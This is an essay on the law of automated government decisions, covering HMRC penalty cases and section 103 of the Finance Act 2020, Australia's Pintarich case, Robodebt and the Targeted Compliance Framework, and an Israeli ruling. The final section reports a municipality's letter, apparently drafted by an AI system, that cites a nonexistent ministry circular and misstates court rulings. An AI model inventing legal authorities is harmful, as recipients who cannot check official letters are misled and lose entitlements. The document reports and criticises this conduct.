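Parliament had avoided this difficulty in benefits law with a provision that section 100 lacked. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefits decision to be made by an officer or by a computer for whose operation an officer is responsible. A claimant therefore can't object to a decision only because no human made it. An officer still answers for the computer, but "operation" is a loose word, and the officer could keep the system running without knowing why it had refused her claim.

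### Officers who set the criteria

Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw each received penalties for filing their 2015–16 returns late. The First-tier Tribunal cancelled them on a point neither man had argued. The duty to file depends on a notice "given" by an officer, and the tribunal thought this meant a named officer. HMRC appealed.

In *The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Nigel Rogers* (2019), usually called *Rogers and Shaw*, the Upper Tribunal held that a notice requiring a tax return need not name anybody, but that someone with the status of an HMRC officer must have authorised it. A police constable, for example, could not lawfully demand a tax return, however official the letter looked.

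HMRC then had to show that officers had authorised these notices, and four of them gave written evidence. A team of officers drew up the criteria for deciding who must file a return and kept them up to date. Computers searched HMRC's database for people who met the criteria, and officers checked a sample of 200 cases. A contractor posted the paper notices. The Upper Tribunal said officers did not have "personally to place stamped letters in post-boxes". It found the process sufficient because officers had decided the criteria and the computer had only identified the people who met them.

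Officers had set a general rule for sending notices instead of deciding each case. None of them had considered Rogers, just as nobody at the food-safety agency had heard of the noodle bar, but he received his notice under criteria that officers had chosen and could explain. That seems enough for a notice to file, because it is a request for information, and HMRC can withdraw a notice sent unnecessarily and cancel the resulting penalties.

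HMRC had also argued that a tribunal hearing a penalty appeal could not question the original notice. The judges rejected this, following an earlier decision and its reasoning that taxpayers would otherwise need judicial review. Judicial review is expensive compared with a £100 penalty, and the time limit for it has usually passed before the penalty arrives.

Even after the ruling, HMRC had to prove an officer's involvement afresh each time a taxpayer disputed it, though not otherwise. Gordon (2020), in *An officer and an automaton*, noted that evidence from one case cannot be used against a different taxpayer. Any taxpayer could therefore, in theory, make HMRC explain the whole system again, and Gordon, a barrister, later represented one who did.

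### Half a million pounds and a microfiche

Marano's £574,422 consisted of two penalties of £287,211 for his missing return. Each was 5% of the £5,744,219 in tax that the return would have shown. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023), he had voluntarily paid that tax during the 2012–13 tax year, before the penalties arrived, and his accountants had told HMRC about the capital gain behind it.

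He challenged HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. HMRC produced a microfiche showing that a return had gone to his address on 6 April 2013, along with computer records of the penalties. Its witness said that the self-assessment system had raised the two large penalties automatically, and nobody explained what any officer had done.

The First-tier Tribunal inferred by elimination who was responsible for the program. If HMRC officers had not authorised it, either outsiders had programmed the computer or nobody had. The tribunal saw no evidence of hacking, and it did not find it credible that in 2013 the system was under the control of "some sort of artificial intelligence, capable of deciding its own parameters". The penalties also matched the statutory amounts exactly, so the tribunal concluded that HMRC staff must have designed the program that calculated them.

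In May 2023 the Upper Tribunal called the inference about the notice to file "no more than speculation". HMRC might have given a consultant the necessary information and left him to build the program, although he had no authority to decide who should receive a penalty, or an outside company might have run the whole system. HMRC had not even shown whose computers produced the records. The Upper Tribunal had the stronger argument. A correct sum shows that whoever wrote the program understood the statute, but that person need not have held any office at HMRC.

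Under the law as it stood in April 2020, the Upper Tribunal would have allowed Marano's appeal on this point. But Parliament had changed the law in July 2020 and backdated the change.

### Section 103

Under section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, anything HMRC does in place of an officer, by computer or otherwise, has the same legal effect as if an officer had done it. Its examples include notices to file and penalties under section 100, the provision on which HMRC had lost to Khan Properties. Courts must treat the section as always having been in force. The only exception is for acts that a court or tribunal had held invalid before 11 March 2020 because no officer had performed them. Khan Properties therefore kept its £100, but the new law applied to Marano, who had no such ruling.

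When the government announced the change in October 2019, HMRC told taxpayers that "nothing will change" for them. For Gordon's client, however, it removed an argument worth more than half a million pounds. Writing four months before the section became law, Gordon agreed that the difficulty of proving officer involvement justified new legislation. But he urged Parliament to apply it only to future notices, and was uneasy about computers issuing penalties without proper human supervision.

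In the Court of Appeal, Gordon argued that section 103 merely allowed officers to use computers, so HMRC still had to prove that an officer was behind the notice. He said "HMRC" in section 103 was a collective name for its commissioners and officers, as it is in another statute. The court rejected this argument in July 2024. It reasoned that, on his reading, the section would provide that officers or commissioners may do what officers may do, which would be almost pointless. Parliament would also have had no need to protect taxpayers who had already won if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement. The judges held that section 103 had moved the focus "from the officer to HMRC as a body". Marano lost because he accepted that the notices came from HMRC.

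The judges expressly left open whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement. Both sides agreed that none of HMRC's computers made decisions themselves. Lady Justice Asplin wrote that the section is "not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", but she did not define the term. The result did not depend on her remark, so a later court could probably depart from it.

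### Rules that nobody wrote

The First-tier Tribunal could dismiss the idea of a self-directing computer because it assumed that a person had written the rules the computer applied. With machine learning, developers supply past cases and a goal, and training produces the rules. Suppose HMRC trained a system on old returns to find people who probably have undeclared income, and sent a notice to file to everyone who scored above 70 out of 100.

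The tribunal's inference would then establish much less. People would still have been involved in choosing the data, picking the cut-off and switching the system on, but accurate results would no longer suggest that an officer had designed the rule behind them. A system trained on a million old penalty notices might learn to charge £100 for a late return even though nobody had programmed it with the statutory amount. The tribunal did not consider that HMRC's own staff could set up a system without any of them knowing what rule it follows.

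Whether notices from the scoring system would satisfy *Rogers and Shaw* depends on what counts as a criterion. If "a score above 70" counts, officers decided the criterion and the notices are valid. But then officers could authorise any system by resolving to follow it, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing. A stricter reading would require a criterion that an officer can state and can check without relying on the machine. The check on 200 cases met that standard, since an officer could look at someone's record and see whether it met the criteria. With the scoring system, an officer could confirm that someone's score was 74, but not that 74 was the correct score.

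Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, gives a real example of a rule too complex to check in this way. Durham police used a tool for predicting reoffending that contained 4.2 million decision points. Casale argues that officials do not control a learning system merely by setting its goal, because it draws inferences they did not specify and can keep changing once in use. An agency can prevent those later changes by freezing a trained system and testing each new version before using it, but people still would not know what rule the system applies.

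The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are less worried. Writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), they compare machine learning to the instruments governments have long used to weigh and measure, which are useful when responsible officials deploy them appropriately. They were writing about American law, but the comparison is helpful elsewhere too. Officials decide that lorries over a certain weight may not cross a bridge, and a scale weighs each lorry. The hypothetical HMRC system resembles a scale that also determines which features make a lorry dangerous.

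### Can a machine act as the minister?

Government departments faced a version of this problem before they had computers. Parliament gives powers to ministers, who cannot exercise them all in person. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a dispute over the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal held that officials may exercise those powers in the minister's place. *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, an essay on the Bar Council's website, explains that the law treats the official as the minister's alter ego rather than strictly a delegate, so her decision is the minister's own.

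Tax law has its own provisions on officers, so this principle did not decide Marano's appeal. It matters more to departments that have no equivalent of section 103 and want an algorithm's output to count as the minister's decision.

The practical case for extending *Carltona* to algorithms is that its original rationale still applies. Ministers could not read every file in 1943 and certainly can't now, and HMRC defended its automated notices on the similar ground that individual decisions would be impractical. Casale gives a less obvious reason, that the principle's limits would also apply to algorithms. When nobody can trace how a learning system reached a result, a court struggles to say whether the reasoning was lawful, but it can still ask whether the minister was entitled to leave that decision to the system. Casale also prefers *Carltona* to the ordinary law of delegation because delegation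 transfers legal accountability along with the decision, and a machine cannot take on that accountability. Under *Carltona*, the minister remains accountable.

The limits come from cases about human officials. In the deportation case *Oladehinde*, the House of Lords required the decision to come from "a person of suitable seniority", and approved two immigration inspectors with 22 and 24 years' experience. Casale suggests that a record of consistent output might substitute for experience. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the 1973 internment of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not made the order himself. Casale takes this to mean that ministers could use algorithms for minor matters but not for serious ones such as predicting who will reoffend. In *Bourgass* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prison managers could not act as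 the Secretary of State to keep prisoners in prolonged solitary confinement, because the rule was meant to give prisoners a check from outside the prison. Casale infers that courts would have to examine the chain of accountability closely when a private company has supplied the algorithm.

It is doubtful that these limits would hold. The Supreme Court's general remarks about gravity in the Adams case were provisional, and earlier courts had let officials decide on deportations and on how long life prisoners must serve. Gravity is also a poor guide to where human judgement is needed. A penalty of £574,422 is grave, but HMRC's computer calculated it by multiplication alone.

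The hard part of Marano's case was whether HMRC should have reduced the penalty for "special circumstances", as the law allows. According to Tax Journal's *Marano special circumstances in penalty cases*, the First-tier Tribunal found fault with how HMRC had decided that question but saw no special circumstances itself. The Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered the early payment, the early disclosure and the size of the penalty, and sent the question to a new panel. If the limit on automation depended on how serious a penalty was, an officer would have had to do the arithmetic in this case. It would make more sense to have a person decide whether to reduce a penalty, whatever the sum.

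The opposing argument is that *Carltona* depends on the official being a person. The Bar Council essay reads *Oladehinde* as requiring a minister to consider whether she can reasonably accept responsibility for what the decision-maker does. It doubts that she could do so for a machine without first satisfying herself that its decisions were explicable, fair and unbiased. Otherwise they might resemble what a judge in 1965 called "spinning a coin or consulting an astrologer". Bateman's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (2019) objects more generally that public law attributes statutory powers to a human being who bears political and social responsibility. It advises lawyers to be sceptical of automating such powers until a system can meet public law's standards, which include giving clear reasons.

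Two older cases that Casale discusses suggest when an official might lawfully rely on someone else's judgment. In one, a housing minister's policy was to refuse planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that the housing minister had not really made the decision himself. In the other, the Audit Commission could lawfully adopt another inspectorate's scores for local councils because the scoring system was "transparent and objective" and the commission could be taken to have accepted it. The cases support the stricter reading of *Rogers and Shaw*, suggesting that officials can adopt a rule as their own if they can find out what it is.

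In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) argues that the law of delegation faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms. Judges shaped this law around the perceived needs of British government in the 1940s. It was ostensibly meant to keep discretion with the decision-makers Parliament had chosen, and so to keep them politically accountable, but Butler argues that it has become a permissive doctrine that lets public bodies delegate a great deal of decision-making.

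If Butler is right, fitting algorithms under *Carltona* would not show that anyone was accountable for them. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they know nothing about. This is tolerable mainly because the official who made each decision knew what she was doing, could have refused, and can explain herself to a superior or a court. Replacing her with an algorithm would keep the minister formally responsible but remove much of what made that responsibility meaningful. Casale expects courts to enforce the limits on *Carltona*, but the history Butler describes gives some reason to expect courts to relax them.

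### From the officer to the institution

Section 103 resembles *Carltona*, but under *Carltona* an official makes the decision and a minister answers for it. Under section 103 the notice is the act of HMRC, with authority that comes from the institution rather than an officer, and the taxpayer need never learn of any individual. The section also relieved HMRC of having to prove who had authorised the system.

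The first of these changes is fairly easy to defend. An officer's name on the notice would not have given Marano a better reason to file. He knew that the demand came from HMRC, and he later persuaded the Upper Tribunal to reopen the size of his penalty. The change is harder to defend where a statute calls for judgement. Section 100 still refers to an officer's opinion about the right amount, and HMRC may now set that amount by computer. As the Court of Appeal acknowledged, HMRC can act only through individuals, so if it has an opinion, some officer must have formed it, either about the case or in a general policy. This matters little where the law fixes the sum. In *MJL Contracts Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), the Upper Tribunal similarly held that an officer need not have considered the amount of a VAT assessment.

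Removing the need for proof is harder to justify. HMRC's barrister accepted in the Upper Tribunal that a human must still be involved, but said that section 103 "does away with the need to prove" it. On that view, HMRC must meet a condition but never has to show that it has. A taxpayer can still argue that a notice is forged or otherwise invalid, but HMRC holds the records that would show whether an officer approved the criteria.

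HMRC had a reasonable complaint, since four witness statements are a lot of work for a £100 penalty. But Parliament could have addressed it by requiring an officer to sign and publish the criteria each year and letting HMRC rely on that document in every appeal. Or it could have copied the Social Security Act and made an officer responsible for the computer. Some Australian statutes treat a computer's output as an official's decision, which is another possible model but has its own problems.

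HMRC probably lacked proof in Marano's case only because it kept poor records. Parliament had fixed the penalty rates, and *Rogers and Shaw* showed that officers set the criteria for the same kind of notice three years later. The backdating is more troubling. Parliament can tell a court in 2024 to treat a notice from 2013 as valid, but it cannot retroactively give the recipient a reason to obey it in 2013. If Marano had a moral duty to file then, it came from the law and the facts at that time, and HMRC never proved the relevant facts.

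The lack of proof would matter much more with a system that had learned its own rules, because an officer might never have approved them. HMRC is interested in such systems, and within two months of section 103 becoming law, the law firm Travers Smith (2020) was considering how HMRC might use the new power as it extended its use of AI. A taxpayer could cite Lady Justice Asplin's remark that the section was not meant to authorise AI, but would first have to find out that HMRC had used it.

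## Australian laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

HMRC argued in court that its computer's notices should be treated as its own acts. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) took the opposite position on a letter that its computer had produced under a deputy commissioner's name. The letter seemed to promise to cancel interest that a taxpayer owed, but the ATO successfully argued that nobody had decided to cancel it.

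### The tax office disowns a letter

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the ATO sent him a statement showing he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) gives both their accounts of the call. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the ATO considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

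Celantano typed details into an ATO letter template, and the computer produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. In it the ATO agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on the due date. The ATO then told him it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it rejected most of his request and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days.

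Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, and that the ATO could not decide the same question twice. All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum would clear the tax and interest on his November statement, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision generally involves a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much.

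According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority took this test from an earlier immigration case. In that case, a refugee tribunal member signed his decision on the same day that the applicant's adviser sent further arguments, and the court had to decide whether it was too late to consider them. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, thought the earlier court's description of a decision was a poor guide because it was written for a different kind of dispute.

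The ruling means that an agency can disown a letter that a reasonable reader would take as its decision, even after the recipient has borrowed and paid money because of it. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. It also said an agency would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion. That is a weak safeguard, because the evidence is about what the agency's own officer was thinking. Pintarich had no way of knowing that Celantano had never read the letter.

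He had some warning that he still owed the debt. Between the letter and his payment, the ATO sent him three statements of account with a growing balance, the first showing A$1,166,902. The ATO later gave this as a reason for cancelling only part of the interest. A careful person might have called to ask. But by then the ATO had given him two inconsistent accounts of the same debt, and the ruling let it choose between them after he had paid.

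Kerr accepted that officials usually think before they decide, but wrote that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A dog catcher who sent out a tax demand would fail that test, but Celantano passed it because he had the authority to cancel the interest and the ATO had assigned him the request. Kerr thought the ATO would have been in the same position if Celantano had dictated a letter, got the wrong text back and signed it without checking. He also worried that the bank may have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

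Under his approach, an agency could still correct its mistakes in some circumstances by arguing that its earlier decision was legally defective and making a new one, though the ATO chose not to argue this. The agency would have to admit that the letter was its own and show what was wrong with it. Under the majority's approach, it can deny having decided anything, and so has no decision to justify. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the ATO could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to hear these arguments because he had raised them too late, so another taxpayer might still succeed with them.

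### Whose decision a program makes

The majority's test could also work against an agency. If a program stops someone's benefit, that person could argue that no decision was made, because a decision requires a mental process. Some Australian statutes address this objection in advance with deeming clauses, which treat a computer's output as an official's decision.

Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019) covers welfare benefits. It allows the Secretary, the public servant who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to be used "under the Secretary's control" for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision that a program makes under this arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary", so the law treats the Secretary as having made decisions that possibly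 no official has seen. Section 103 of the British Finance Act 2020, by contrast, attributes acts done by computer to HMRC as a body.

Immigration law has a wider version in section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, which lets the minister use computer programs to make decisions, exercise powers and comply with obligations, and treats all of this as done by the minister (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). The section applies to a list of provisions in the Act, but the minister can add others by legislative instrument. The minister therefore answers for the programs and also has a large say in how much they may do.

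Section 495B is much narrower. It lets the minister replace a program's decision only if an official certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly. The new decision must be one that the same provision allowed, and it must be more favourable to the applicant. The minister has no duty even to consider using this power, no matter who asks.

The requirement that the new decision be more favourable protects visa applicants, because the minister cannot use section 495B to do to them what the ATO did to Pintarich. The need for a certificate of malfunction is a bigger problem. If a program refuses 500 visas because its developers misread a rule about bank statements, every refusal is wrong, but an official might hesitate to certify a malfunction because the program ran exactly as they built it. Section 495B might then not help the applicants, though they may be able to seek review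 elsewhere.

Deeming clauses settle whose decision an output is, but not who worked out its content. Hogan-Doran's 2017 article *Computer says "no"* relays questions from Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court, including whether a minister who delegates a decision to an automated system has given the power to the programmer, the policy-maker, the authorised official or the computer. Perry doubted that "delegation" was the right word, because a program, unlike a human delegate, never truly acts independently of its programmer or the agency. Her reasoning is more convincing for programs whose rules people wrote than for systems that learn their own. In either case, a deeming clause makes the question of who holds the power less urgent for the person affected, because they know which official to name in an appeal.

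A deeming clause might have helped Pintarich. If tax law had treated the program's output as the commissioner's decision, Celantano's state of mind would have mattered much less. But the ATO could have replied that it had arranged for the program to print letters, not to decide who should pay interest. The result would depend on what the program had authority to do, and the ATO would probably hold the only records of that.

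### Robodebt

A deeming clause cannot give officials a power they lack. Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, shows why this matters. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in ATO records. When the figures did not match, it asked people to explain the difference, often for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the result.

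Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives an income of A$500 in each. Under a simplified income test that reduces benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she would get a demand for A$2,600 even though she owed nothing.

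A man who earned A$500 every fortnight, claimed benefits all year and hid his wages would have the same A$13,000 in ATO records, but he really would owe A$5,200 on the same test. Nobody could use the annual figure to tell the two cases apart, so it could justify asking questions but not prove a debt.

Even if section 6A made each of these calculations the Secretary's own decision, the Secretary had no power to make that decision. The section covers only purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions, and the benefits depended on what people had earned in particular fortnights. An official who did the same division by hand would have produced an equally invalid demand. In 2017, Hogan-Doran used Centrelink's system to illustrate how an error in automation can take an agency outside its legal powers.

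The government did not concede the point until November 2019. Deanna Amato had sued over a demand for about A$2,750, and the government had taken her tax refund to put towards it. When Centrelink obtained her actual pay records, it worked out that she owed A$1.48. The government accepted that averaged income could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the debt. The Federal Court declared the demand invalid by consent, so no judge had to rule on a contested argument about averaging.

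In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. The government had promised refunds in May 2020, and the settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025, after more evidence emerged about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

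Much of that evidence came from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, which reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might need new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it in draft. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning that Centrelink was pursuing them for money. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

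### Did the demands bind anyone?

The government made Robodebt's demands without the legal power to do so, but that does not quite settle whether a recipient had a moral reason to pay. A restaurant owner can reasonably accept a duty to obey a fallible food-safety agency if she can get its mistakes corrected, and a Robodebt recipient might reasonably have accepted a similar duty on the same condition.

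Robodebt formally met that condition, since recipients could ask for an internal review, go to a tribunal, and go to court. A defender of the scheme could say the government was accountable throughout, because the courts were open and the government eventually repaid the money.

The government could correct individual debts without having to defend its method, which left it free to send the same demand to everyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department carried on averaging and did not appeal; an appeal would have risked a binding ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero before a court could decide whether it had been lawful.

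So being able to hold the government to account did not give the demands authority. Officials had been warned about the method and had not resolved the doubt, so a recipient in 2016 could not reasonably accept a duty to pay first and argue later. Refunds in 2020 returned the money, but could not give people a reason to have paid it four years earlier. Raz's test gives the same result for people like the woman in the example. She had good reason to repay real overpayments, but she had not been overpaid, so obeying the demand would not have helped her do that.

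The man who hid his wages had a duty to repay because he had taken money he was not entitled to, and the averaged demand added nothing to that duty. Only the demands for money lacked authority. The government could lawfully ask claimants for information, so a recipient may have had good reason to answer Centrelink's questions but no reason to pay the sum it demanded.

### The law changed and the program did not

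Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start, whereas a later failure involved a program that lost its legal basis when Parliament changed the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a system that the government introduced in 2018. The system can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of unemployed people who persistently fail to complete required tasks without a reasonable excuse.

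According to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*, officials originally had to cut or cancel payments for persistent failures. A 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances first, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. The Ombudsman found that it had unlawfully cancelled at least 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence (2025), an anti-poverty charity, noted that further errors cancelled another 45 people's payments after the government had supposedly paused the process.

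A program could produce the same cancellation for the same missed appointment before and after the 2022 law, but only the earlier cancellation would be lawful. Perry had warned of this risk, noting that laws change and that agencies must keep their systems up to date. Testing the program against its original specification would not have exposed the problem, because the specification was also out of date.

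Section 6A treats the decision as the Secretary's, but it does not treat the Secretary as having considered the person's circumstances, so it does not make the cancellations lawful. If it deemed the Secretary to have done everything the law requires, Parliament could never give officials a real discretion without first repealing it. Several European countries have stricter rules against automating discretion, but these cancellations were unlawful in Australia even without a general ban.

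The delay in stopping the system recalls Robodebt. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the employment department received draft legal advice in March 2024 that it risked acting contrary to the law. The Ombudsman thought the department should have acted at once. Instead it kept the system running, and in the Ombudsman's view appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. These people relied on the payments to live. While unsure of its powers, the department could have paused cancellations and accepted that a few people might receive payments they should have lost.

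The government has since started to put people back into the process. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in new funding, largely for human decision-makers who will consider individual circumstances before anyone loses a payment. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department (DEWR) promises compensation through a "targeted approach" that concentrates on those most likely to have suffered detriment. Someone whose payment was cancelled unlawfully may therefore get nothing if the government considers that she no longer needed the money. In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) extended the inquiry to decisions by employment service providers, which the government must also oversee.

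### Reform by late 2026

Holmes recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 41 submissions. Participants wanted agencies to disclose when they use automation, explain the resulting decisions, and give staff ways to intervene and correct errors. Only 20 people answered the department's survey. Eighteen thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, half wanted stricter rules for automated decisions than for human ones, and none wanted looser rules. In August 2025 the department was still considering the feedback.

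The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission legislation, advises that an automated system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under a statute. Agencies must consult the Attorney-General's Department about any new deeming clause, and should seek its advice before automating anything that involves discretion or judgement. Parliamentary committees will also check whether a program would apply fixed criteria to decisions that officials should make case by case. The note does not state official policy.

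The guidance also calls for a natural person, identified by position or title, to have ultimate responsibility for each automated decision. This would normally be the minister or a senior official such as the departmental secretary. However, the list of suitable nominees includes an agency with separate legal personality, which is not a natural person. Australian clauses that nominate an agency would be closer to the British model, in which an institution rather than an individual is responsible for the output.

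Naming a senior person is useful, but section 6A already named the Secretary while Robodebt was running. The missing safeguard was a way to make one successful appeal correct the error for everyone. Parliament could require an agency to publish tribunal rulings against its automated systems and, within a fixed time, either appeal each ruling or stop using the method. Carney's ruling might then have ended income averaging in 2017.

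In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making, with the Attorney-General leading the work (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). The framework still did not exist on 7 September, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Chaney, 2026). The bill would provide for transparency about where agencies use automation, mandatory human oversight of high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and a right to fast review.

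Chaney takes her main example from recent aged-care funding decisions. She says that for most of a year an algorithm determined older Australians' funding and no human could override a wrong result. The government changed this after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, but by her account staff can still correct only results that are "clearly incorrect". This limits them to certain kinds of mistake, as section 495B limits the minister, so nobody would have the power to change an assessment that was merely doubtful.

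## Officials who sign what an AI system wrote

Australia's reforms would put officials back into decisions that agencies had automated. But an official can take part in a decision without deciding much. She might sign a letter that an AI system wrote without checking whether it is true, and the recipient will probably assume that somebody thought about his case.

### A circular that did not exist

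The Israeli Supreme Court's *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026) began as a dispute over school transport. Nevo Ben Cohen, a special education pupil whose parents live apart, spends eight of every 14 days with his mother and six with his father. In March 2023 his father moved to a flat six or seven kilometres from the school and asked the municipality to provide transport from there. It agreed at first, but in September 2023 the deputy director of its education department told the father that Nevo was not entitled to the transport because his mother had custody.

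The father tried again through a lawyer in April 2025, and the municipality's refusal in May looked far more thorough. It cited an Education Ministry circular on transport for special education pupils with separated parents, quoted three sections of it, and relied on three court rulings. The lawyer could not find the circular and asked the ministry for a copy. The ministry replied that it knew of no such circular and that a different procedure covered the matter. The municipality did not answer when the lawyer asked it to explain.

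The father went to court, and in July 2025 the parties settled. The son would get transport from his father's home whenever he did not need it from his mother's. They described this as more than the law required, and no court has decided whether the boy was entitled to it. The District Court then refused to make the municipality pay the father's legal costs, and he appealed only that decision.

Vice President Noam Sohlberg, who wrote the main judgment, inferred from the letter that the municipality had used AI. The circular did not exist, and the two rulings he discussed did not contain what the letter attributed to them. The municipality continued making the same mistake in court, where it quoted a nonexistent judgment in arguing against paying costs. Its reply to Sohlberg's specific question about AI cited a real judgment for a point that the judgment does not make. The municipality also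 argued that a wrong quotation was a technical error that left its decision sound, and its lawyer blamed interns for any errors in the court papers. Sohlberg answered that a lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for it, whether an intern or a machine drafted it.

In two cases in 2025, the Israeli Supreme Court had imposed low costs or none on people who cited invented judgments, because the problem was new. This time it ordered the municipality to pay NIS 30,000, especially because of how it had handled the father's request.

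Unlike the ATO, which disowned the letter it sent to Pintarich, the municipality never tried to disown its letter. The Israeli judges treated the letter as the municipality's decision even though, on their account, hardly anyone had thought about its contents. For them, the lack of thought made it a bad decision, which the municipality had to answer for, whereas in Australia it meant there was no decision. The Israeli result is close to what Justice Kerr wanted in his dissent in *Pintarich*.

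### Arbitrary, or outside the municipality's power?

Sohlberg considered the decision arbitrary. In Israeli law, an authority can act arbitrarily without bad faith if it relies on its power alone and doesn't consider the facts and reasons before it. He thought blind reliance on an AI system easily fits that description, because in substance nobody has exercised discretion. The municipality had also probably failed in its duty to give reasons, since invented reasons hardly satisfy that duty.

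Sohlberg considered the letter to the father worse than the court papers. The other side's lawyer and then a judge can catch a false citation in court, but a citizen who receives an official-looking letter usually cannot check it and will probably accept it. People with the least knowledge and money would suffer most. Because few of these letters will ever reach a court, he wanted judges to apply stricter review to those that do and to grant substantial remedies, so that agencies have a reason to take care.

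The sum in this case may not be much of an incentive to check letters. Suppose one letter in 20 contains an invented rule, and one in 50 of those leads to an order to pay NIS 30,000. The municipality would then pay once for every 1,000 letters it sends, an average of NIS 30 a letter, which would not cover much checking.

In her concurring opinion in the Israeli Supreme Court, Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz suggested that in some cases the flaw may call into question whether the authority had the power to decide at all. An Israeli public body may not give up its discretion, or delegate a power without explicit authorisation. She accepted that officials can use AI for help, much as they use a calculator, a database or a drafting tool. But once the judgement comes mainly from the system rather than the person, the agency may have unlawfully delegated its power, in effect to both the software and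 the private companies that built it.

The two judges' objections call for different remedies. Sohlberg objected because AI systems still sometimes invent things, and he left open whether an agency could do without people once a system became more reliable than professionals. If Kanfi-Steinitz is right, a municipality with a flawless system would still need the legislature's permission before letting it decide, although she too allowed that better technology might one day make her particular safeguards obsolete. In terms of the derivative argument, she questions whether the municipality's authority includes the right to produce its decisions this way.

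Her distinction between help and delegation is hard to apply to the facts. The municipality had already refused transport in September 2023 for a reason of its own, and the judgment does not connect that refusal with AI. An official may have decided to refuse again and asked a chatbot for a letter to justify it. In that case the AI was a drafting tool, and the fault lay in the false reasons. Or the official may have asked the chatbot whether the boy was entitled and copied out the answer, in which case the system made the decision. The letter could have been identical either way. Kanfi-Steinitz thought it beyond dispute that a human would have produced a completely different outcome, but the earlier refusal makes that less certain. Sohlberg's diagnosis is safer because it holds in both cases.

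Kanfi-Steinitz said that an official reviewing an AI system's output should understand the system's strengths and limits and have the competence and authority to reject its recommendations. In her view, a formal or passive check is not enough. The agency may also have to monitor the output continuously and compare it with human decisions in similar cases. Before introducing a system, the agency should examine whether the decision is suitable for AI and whether the model is reliable enough. How much of this an agency must do depends on the decision and the system.

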